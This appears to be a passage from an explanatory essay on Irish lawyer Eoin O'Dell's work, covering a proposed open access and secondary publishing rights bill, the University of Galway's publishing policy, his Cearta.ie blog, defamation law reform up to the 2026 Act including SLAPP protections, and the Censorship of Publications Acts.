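The drafters' claim to leave the balance of copyright undisturbed is true of ownership, since the rule on first ownership would not change, but it is harder to accept for the Bill's effects. In *Copyright balance, technological protection measures, rights management information, and fair dealing*, a post from June 2024, O'Dell (2024) listed the interests that copyright seeks to balance, including authors, users and the "big content companies" to which authors transfer their rights. Journal publishers belong on that list. Under the Bill, they could still own an article but could no longer be its only source, so they would lose the exclusivity that gives ownership much of its value.

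Other supporters of secondary publishing rights are more direct about this. *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, a proposal for an EU-wide right, recommends such laws as a tool for "rebalancing the bargaining powers of authors and publishers". That is a better defence of the Irish Bill than the drafters' own, because if publishers can impose terms on authors who have little choice, the existing balance is not obviously worth preserving.

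The drafters had good reason to avoid copyright, given the limits in the 2001 Copyright Directive, but calling the new right "non-copyright" may not be enough to escape them. The directive gives authors the exclusive right to make their works available online, and the draft borrows its definition of "make available" from the directive. A law that lets a university do this without the owner's permission works much like an exception. The directive's research exception covers only non-commercial purposes, while the draft's default licence allows commercial reuse. After the Court of Justice's rulings in *Funke Medien* and *Pelham*, publishers would have an obvious ground for a challenge.

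Six member states nevertheless had some form of secondary publishing right by 2025: Germany, France, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Bulgaria. Their example partly supports O'Dell's case. The Dutch rule can be described as a limit on what authors may sign away in a contract, but the Irish draft is harder to describe that way because it also empowers funders, who may never have owned the copyright.

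Publishers also object on economic grounds. Knowledge Rights 21's *The Right Thing to Do* (2026) reports their argument that subscriptions and author fees pay for peer review, editorial checks and the investigation of misconduct. The group replies that publishers disclose so little about their costs that it is rarely clear how much of the money goes to this work. Knowledge Rights 21 is a campaigner that helped to fund SCOIR, but its demand for evidence is fair. The reply does not show that journals could do the same work with less money. An Irish Act alone would pose little threat to most international journals, because few of their articles come from Ireland and libraries would still need subscriptions for the rest. Irish journals and book publishers would be more exposed.

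### The 2025 draft and the European proposals

By November 2025, the project was presenting its draft as the Research Outputs and Open Access Bill 2025, without "Copyright and Related Rights" in the title. The new name suits drafters who did not want to reopen copyright law, though a court would look at the Bill's effect, not its title. O'Dell spoke about the Bill at a Trinity seminar that month. The seminar announcement, Trinity College Dublin's *Who Owns Our Knowledge?* (2025), described Ireland as preparing for the Bill. This was optimistic, since Sharma, who had worked on the text, still called it a draft in May 2026.

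Slovenia offers a precedent for legislating on open access outside copyright law. In *The Case for SPR in the ERA Act*, Bogataj Jančič (2026) explains that Slovenia put both remedies into its research legislation. It required rights retention in 2021 for research that was at least half publicly funded, and added a secondary publishing right in May 2025.

An EU-wide right would help Ireland more, because it could remove the doubt about the 2001 directive. Campaigners wanted one in the European Research Area Act, a planned EU law on research, but by October 2026 there was talk of moving it to a possible copyright reform in 2027. Wyber (2026), in *Joint Statement by KR21, ALLEA, LIBER and SPARC Europe*, warned that the move could leave researchers caught between funders who demand open access and publishers who restrict it, without enough money for publication fees. Bogataj Jančič reported on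 4 December 2026 that the European Commission had published its proposal for the Act without the right, though the EU's legislators can still add it.

### The University of Galway's policy

SCOIR has had a more immediate effect through university policy, which does not require legislation from the Oireachtas. The University of Galway was the first Irish institution to adopt a research publishing policy based on the project's framework, according to University of Galway Library's *Open Research Forum* (2026). The policy requires authors to make their publications openly available as soon as a journal accepts them, unless an approved exception applies, and to deposit either the accepted manuscript or the published version in the university's repository.

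Staff also give the university a non-exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide licence to share a version of their work under an open licence. If they grant this licence before signing a publisher's contract, a publisher that knew about it generally takes the copyright subject to it. The biologist's university could then share the accepted manuscript even without a new Act.

Galway's policy binds its staff but not publishers, who can refuse an article or ask its author to promise that no free copy will appear. The Bill would make that promise void. Without the Bill, an author who makes the promise will have to break either it or the university's rules. Research Ireland's own policy also supports immediate open access for publications that researchers submit on or after 7 April 2025. An author can therefore tell a publisher that the funder leaves no choice, which is a stronger position than asking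 for a favour.

### Artificial intelligence

O'Dell's public record on AI is small. In 2024 he gave a talk on the fundamentals of copyright law and AI at Trinity's Arts and Humanities Research Festival. Trinity Long Room Hub's *Blurred Lines in Legal Doctrine* (2024) describes the talk as examining recent music cases involving Pink Floyd, Marvin Gaye, Robin Thicke, Olivia Rodrigo and others. The title refers to a song by Thicke and Pharrell Williams that an American jury found in 2015 had infringed the copyright in Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Critics of the verdict complained that the two men had borrowed only a style, which copyright does not protect.

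In April 2024 he also took part in "Regulating in an Uncertain Future - AI and Beyond", an event that Trinity College Dublin's *Technologies, Law and Society* lists under his name and four others. He has published no developed position on AI training, liability for AI systems or AI safety. His committee proposed a content-mining exception in 2013, but that was years before generative AI was in wide use, so the proposal can't be treated as his position on these issues.

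## The Cearta.ie blog and the argument for freer speech

O'Dell has made much of his case for freer speech on his blog Cearta.ie, named after the Irish word for "rights". He launched it between 2003 and early 2010, since the announcement already called him a Fellow of Trinity and a biographical note of February 2010 mentioned the blog. Its teaser was "Either the High Court is wrong, or I am", and O'Dell spent years attacking that court's ruling on damages for data protection breaches. IALS, a legal research institute in London, lists contract, restitution, freedom of expression, the media, intellectual property and internet law among the blog's subjects. The Open Legal Blog Archive also includes a post about a television drama on art detectives.

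The blog went offline sometime after September 2012. McGarr Solicitors, an Irish law firm, responded with a tribute that called O'Dell one of Ireland's "foremost public educators" and quoted a High Court judgment from that month. He later revived the blog and was posting often in 2026. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, has republished many of his posts since about October 2012. LexBlog, a network of law blogs, shows the opening lines of his posts.

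### From a judge's remark to a wider defence

O'Dell began a post that Inforrm (2020) republished with a libel action by Chris Gordon, head of security at the body that regulates Irish horse racing. A jury found that a racehorse trainers' association had defamed Gordon and awarded him €300,000. The association had relied on qualified privilege, which protects a defamatory statement if the speaker had a duty or interest in making it and the audience had a duty or interest in hearing it. A claimant can defeat the defence by proving malice. The judge remarked that qualified privilege is meant to balance two constitutional rights, freedom of expression and the right to a good name.

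Irish judges often talk about this balance, but O'Dell complained that it rarely affects the result. He looked for places in defamation law where it could. In 1988 the Supreme Court had refused to extend qualified privilege to a speaker who honestly but unjustifiably believed that the audience was entitled to the information. But in 2003 a High Court judge adopted a newer English version of the defence, which protects responsible reporting on matters of public interest, and in 2007 another judge followed a simplified form of it. Section 26 of the Defamation Act 2009 then created a separate public interest defence, which seemed to make the English version redundant.

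The judge in Gordon's case held that qualified privilege had survived the 2009 Act. O'Dell reasoned that, if so, the public interest defence judges had built from it must also have survived, and that judges could keep developing it in light of the Constitution. A newspaper whose section 26 defence failed might then still have another, without any new legislation.

The first step is sound because section 18 of the Act preserves qualified privilege by reference to the law in force immediately before the section took effect, which supports the survival of the earlier decisions. The second step is doubtful because the section gives judges little encouragement to add to those decisions.

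O'Dell also had to address *McDonagh v Sunday Newspapers* (2017), in which the Supreme Court said that substantive change to the balance was a matter for legislation. The Court of Appeal had held that a newspaper has a constitutional right to publish what is true. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and doubted that truth alone was enough. O'Dell thought the Court of Appeal had overstated the right and the Supreme Court had understated it. He pointed out that in 1998 the Supreme Court itself had read the Constitution as protecting the communication of facts as well as opinions. This is a good answer to the narrow reading of the right, but it does not refute the Court's view that reform belongs to the Oireachtas.

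### The American rule

He had been writing about the same problem since 1990, when the *Dublin University Law Journal* published his article on whether *New York Times v Sullivan* should influence Irish law. That case arose from an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, which contained some factual errors. A police commissioner in Alabama sued and won $500,000. In 1964 the United States Supreme Court overturned the award and held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite. American courts later applied the rule to other public figures.

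Suppose a newspaper reports that a councillor took money from a builder. The reporter checked the story with two people who seemed reliable, but it is untrue. In the United States, the councillor would lose a defamation case. In Ireland in 1990, the councillor would normally have won, because the law presumed that a defamatory statement was false and an honest mistake was generally no defence. A rule based on reasonableness falls between the two, and the outcome would depend on how well the reporter had checked.

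The case for the American rule is that people who discuss public affairs will sometimes get facts wrong, and will say less if every mistake may cost them a fortune. The objection is that a person defamed by a careless newspaper may get nothing, which carries more weight in Ireland because of the constitutional right to a good name. The Law Reform Commission, the state's advisory body on legislation, gave several chapters of its 1991 paper on defamation to American law. They include a chapter on its merits and a passage on "reservations as to the modern case law".

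In the 2020 post, O'Dell cited his article to dispute a High Court judge's view that only the legislature could add a reasonableness test to qualified privilege. He has therefore long held that judges can adapt defamation law to the Constitution, although he has put as much effort into changing the statute.

### The 2003 report and the Defamation Act 2009

He first had an official opportunity to do so in September 2002, when Michael McDowell, the Minister for Justice, asked a Legal Advisory Group on Defamation to recommend reforms. Hugh Mohan, a senior barrister, chaired the group, and The Irish Times' *Minister sets up group on libel law reform* listed O'Dell as a member. The group reported in March 2003 and attached a draft scheme for a Bill, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper.

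Its main proposals appear in The Irish Times' *Body to investigate media complaints recommended*. The table compares them with the Act that the Oireachtas passed six years later.

| Proposal in 2003 | Defamation Act 2009 |
|---|---|
| Defence of "reasonable publication" on matters of public interest | Section 26 protects "fair and reasonable publication", but with a long list of factors |
| Defence of innocent publication, with provision for internet providers | Section 27 contains the defence, but does not fit it to the EU rules on internet providers |
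| Press Council created by statute | The minister can recognise a council set up by the press |
| Fast procedure before a judge alone | Section 34 allows a judge to decide clear cases without a jury |
| One year to sue, with exceptions but a general limit of six | One year, which a court can extend to two |
| Sworn statement from the claimant | Section 8 requires sworn statements from both sides |

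The group also advised keeping the presumption that a defamatory statement is false, and the Act kept it, so the main difference from American law remained.

The resemblance is close, although the group was not the only source of these ideas. A commission on the newspaper industry had called for extensive changes in 1996. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, "largely endorses" the group's recommendations (IFEX, *ARTICLE 19 comments on recommendations*, 2004). McDowell was more guarded. He had wanted an Act by the end of 2004, but in January of that year he told the Dáil that it was "the group's report, not a report by me" (Oireachtas, 2004). The government did not introduce a Bill until 2006, and the Act came into force on 1 January 2010.

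A month later, O'Dell (2010), in *Trouble in the Blog O'Sphere*, called it a "welcome, but incomplete, reform". His example was a little-known blogger who had written about a senior civil servant and the civil servant's girlfriend in 2006. After a complaint, the blogger took the blog down and published an apology supplied by the couple's lawyer, but still had to settle for €100,000. O'Dell noted that the new Act told courts to consider how widely a statement had circulated, which could reduce damages where hardly anyone had read a post. He thought the section 26 defence might have helped the blogger too, though he called it "hobbled".

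His larger complaint was that the Act took little account of online publication. He also suggested that bloggers who contribute to public debate might one day claim the constitutional protection that newspapers have. The High Court accepted a version of this in September 2012, when Mr Justice Hogan held that a blogger could be an "organ of public opinion" as readily as the radio, press and cinema that the Constitution names.

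### The dispute over Brian Cowen's privacy

The Press Council and the Press Ombudsman, who hears complaints first, gave people a way to challenge a newspaper without going to court. In January 2013, O'Dell learned from a press report that Brian Cowen, Taoiseach (prime minister) from 2008 to 2011, intended to use it against the Irish Mail on Sunday. The paper had published a story and photographs of Cowen attending a leadership course at Stanford University the previous summer.

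In *I know what you did last Summer, Mr Cowen*, O'Dell (2013) predicted that the complaint would fail. The press code allows newspapers to publish private details where the public interest justifies it, and Cowen was a former Taoiseach who had taken the course with a possible return to politics in mind. The code also restricts photographs taken in "private places", but O'Dell argued that private property is not always a private place, giving a sports stadium as an example. He thought the campus was similar but admitted that the classroom was closer to being a private place.

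Jonathan McCully replied on another media law blog that Cowen no longer held office and that the public learned nothing about how he had governed from pictures of him at lunch. In *I still know what you did last summer, Mr Cowen*, O'Dell (2013) accepted that the complaint was stronger than he had thought, but still did not think it should succeed. He argued that Cowen remained a public figure because his decisions during the financial crisis still dominated Irish politics. The pictures, unlike those in the leading European and English cases, did not show him with his family or seeking medical help.

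The newspaper then apologised, acknowledging that Cowen had paid for the course himself and attended in a private capacity. O'Dell (2013), in *I will always know what you did last summer, Mr Cowen*, concluded that McCully's analysis "must have been closer to the mark". He conceded more than he needed to, because the apology came out of mediation and the Ombudsman never ruled on whether the public interest justified the story.

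Cowen's solicitor, Paul Tweed (2013), said in *It's not about what Mr Cowen did last summer* that O'Dell had commented on a confidential process without knowing that the complaint was already under way. He objected that newspapers had to follow a press code while their online competitors did not. His main point was that a remedy after publication comes too late. He said journalists often send hostile questions only hours before a newspaper goes to print, when they have already decided to run the story. Tweed wanted a regulator with power to delay publication for about 48 hours while the subject gathered evidence that the story was plainly false or breached a fundamental right. An applicant who failed might have to pay costs.

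O'Dell and Tweed both preferred the Ombudsman to the courts for a complaint like this one. They differed over whom the system should favour while the facts are uncertain. Under O'Dell's reasoning, the newspaper can publish and then justify itself, while Tweed would let the subject of the story delay publication for two days.

The short delay Tweed proposes would have let Cowen prove who had paid for the course. It would have done much less to settle the dispute about the photographs, which depended on a judgment about the public interest. A politician facing an awkward story before a vote would also have a strong reason to ask for 48 hours, and the threat of costs might not deter someone wealthy. But Tweed is right that a later apology reaches only some of the people who saw the original story.

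### The 2024 Bill and the 2026 Act

O'Dell kept pressing for reform of the 2009 Act. In September 2017 he published "It's Time to Abolish Juries in Defamation Cases", a post cited in the article *Irish Defamation Law and the Jury*. Inforrm reported that, after the businessman Denis O'Brien's libel action against the Sunday Business Post, O'Dell wrote in that newspaper that the case should never have reached the High Court, and urged the government to publish its review of the Act. The review appeared in March 2022, an outline of a Bill followed a year later, and the Dáil began debating the Defamation (Amendment) Bill 2024 in September 2024.

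The government presented the Bill as a balance between freedom of expression, a person's good name and access to justice. Oireachtas' *Defamation (Amendment) Bill 2024* (2024) records the minister who opened the debate describing it this way, and Jim O'Callaghan, the Minister for Justice, used almost the same words when the Bill passed in 2026. He meant access to justice for both sides, since cheaper and quicker proceedings should help people with damaged reputations as well as people facing baseless claims. O'Callaghan regarded anonymous online defamation as the biggest problem with the existing law, according to The Irish Times, and expected judges to make fewer excessive awards than juries.

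O'Dell did not think the Bill struck the balance. In a post summarised on LexBlog, he argued that it failed to protect public interest speech, particularly because it gave inadequate protection against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are abusive claims brought to deter people from speaking on public matters. More than 30 organisations made the same criticism in Index on Censorship's *Ireland’s Defamation (Amendment) Bill fails to protect public interest speech* (2025), a week after the Dáil passed the Bill by 83 votes to 61.

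A developer might sue a tenant who wrote online that the developer's flats had unsafe wiring. Even if the statement is true, the tenant may withdraw it because a defence would cost more than they earn in a year. The Bill let the tenant ask the court to dismiss the case early as manifestly unfounded, or to order security for costs, which makes the claimant set money aside in case the claim fails. If the court declared the case a SLAPP, it could award the tenant more generous costs and damages.

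The difficulty arises when a claim is weak but not hopeless. The developer might have an expert who would say the wiring was safe, and the tenant would then struggle to show that the claim was manifestly unfounded. Index on Censorship's *Ireland defamation Bill amendments 2024* (2025) therefore proposed putting the burden on the claimant. The developer would have to satisfy the judge that the claim was likely to succeed and that the harm was serious enough to outweigh the public interest in the tenant's speech. This would protect tenants much better, but it would also end some honest claims before the claimant had seen the other side's documents.

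The Ireland Anti-SLAPP Network, a coalition of campaigners, lawyers and academics, was harsher in Irish Legal News' *Irish bill on SLAPPs will be ‘impotent in practice’*. It also warned that Ireland could end up before the EU courts, because a directive required a full set of protections by May 2026 and the Bill covered only defamation. Someone who wants to silence a critic can also sue for breach of copyright, privacy or data protection.

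The Dáil agreed to the last Seanad amendments on 11 February 2026, and the Bill became the Defamation (Amendment) Act 2026 on 19 February. Most of it came into force on 1 March, according to the law firm DWF's guide *Defamation reform in Ireland* (2026).

| Criticism or demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove juries, as O'Dell had urged in 2017 | Met: a judge now decides High Court defamation cases alone |
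| Protect public interest speech better | Partly met: the Act simplifies the section 26 defence |
| Protect SLAPP targets in defamation cases | Partly met: early dismissal, security for costs, declarations, costs and damages |
| Protect SLAPP targets in other kinds of case | Not met by the Act: the government published only the outline of a second Bill |
| Make every claimant show serious harm, as in England | Met for companies only |

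The Department of Justice's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan announces passage of Defamation Bill through Oireachtas* lists the SLAPP safeguards, but not the shift in the burden of proof that campaigners wanted. The government went beyond the directive by applying the safeguards to purely Irish defamation cases as well as cross-border ones. On the day the first Bill passed, the department published the outline of the second, which would extend the same protections to all other civil and commercial proceedings. Officials still had to draft the full Bill, and the EU deadline was less than three months away.

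The rule on serious harm still lets individuals bring small claims, a gap O'Dell had noticed earlier. When a man won €500 for a "fleeting" defamation, O'Dell asked whether the law should concern itself with such a trifle. The Act does give shops a new defence when staff ask a customer in good faith for proof of payment, which should remove one common source of minor cases.

McDowell, the former minister who had commissioned the 2003 report and was by then an independent senator, opposed the removal of juries. He warned that the media would eventually turn on any judge who repeatedly ruled against them or disbelieved certain kinds of witness. That could happen, but a judge must give reasons that an appeal court can examine, while a jury gives none. In *McDonagh*, two appeal courts disagreed about whether a jury could reasonably have reached its verdict, and neither had the jury's reasons to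 consult.

### The Censorship of Publications Acts

In 2026 O'Dell began a series on a much older restriction, the Censorship of Publications Acts of 1929, 1946 and 1967, which allow a state board to ban books and magazines it considers indecent or obscene. The books it banned include *The Tailor and Ansty*, Eric Cross's portrait of a couple in the Cork Gaeltacht, an Irish-speaking district.

O'Dell's criticism centred on six words: indecency, obscenity, immorality, vice, depravity and corruption. He called them "capricious words and fickle concepts" and argued that they make the Acts unconstitutionally uncertain. The general principle is that people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and that officials should not be free to decide it case by case. The 1929 Act, for example, defines "indecent" as including whatever suggests or incites "sexual immorality or unnatural vice",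 or is likely in a similar way to "corrupt or deprave". Because the definition relies on other vague words, it gives publishers little guidance, and two boards appointed twenty years apart could apply it in opposite ways.

He then turned to the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear the law. Suppose a small publisher has a novel with explicit scenes and enough money for one print run. A ban would make the whole run unsaleable in Ireland. If the publisher cannot predict the board's decision, the safe course is to cut the scenes or reject the book. The board then never acts, so no court considers whether a ban would have been lawful.

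The courts have had few chances to consider the Acts. O'Dell initially described *Melton Enterprises v Censorship of Publications Board* (2003) as the only case he knew of in the higher courts, but later wrote two posts about an earlier case brought by the Irish Family Planning Association.

The uncertainty argument is strong in principle, but the chilling effect must be slight at present because nobody can ban anything. The board has had no members since November 2021 and its appeal board had been defunct since 2012, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Censorship law dating from 1929 to be repealed* (2023). The danger is that a minister could appoint a new board without a vote in the Oireachtas.

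The government approved the repeal of the Acts in November 2023. In the Department of Justice's *Minister McEntee proposes new bill*, Helen McEntee, then the minister responsible, cited a "dramatic shift" in Irish social values since the 1920s. In April 2026 The Journal reported that Patrick O'Donovan, the Minister for Culture, had told the Dáil that steps towards repeal were under way. O'Dell replied in a post that gave three reasons why repeal was "sadly" not imminent. The Acts were still on the statute book when he returned to the subject later that year.
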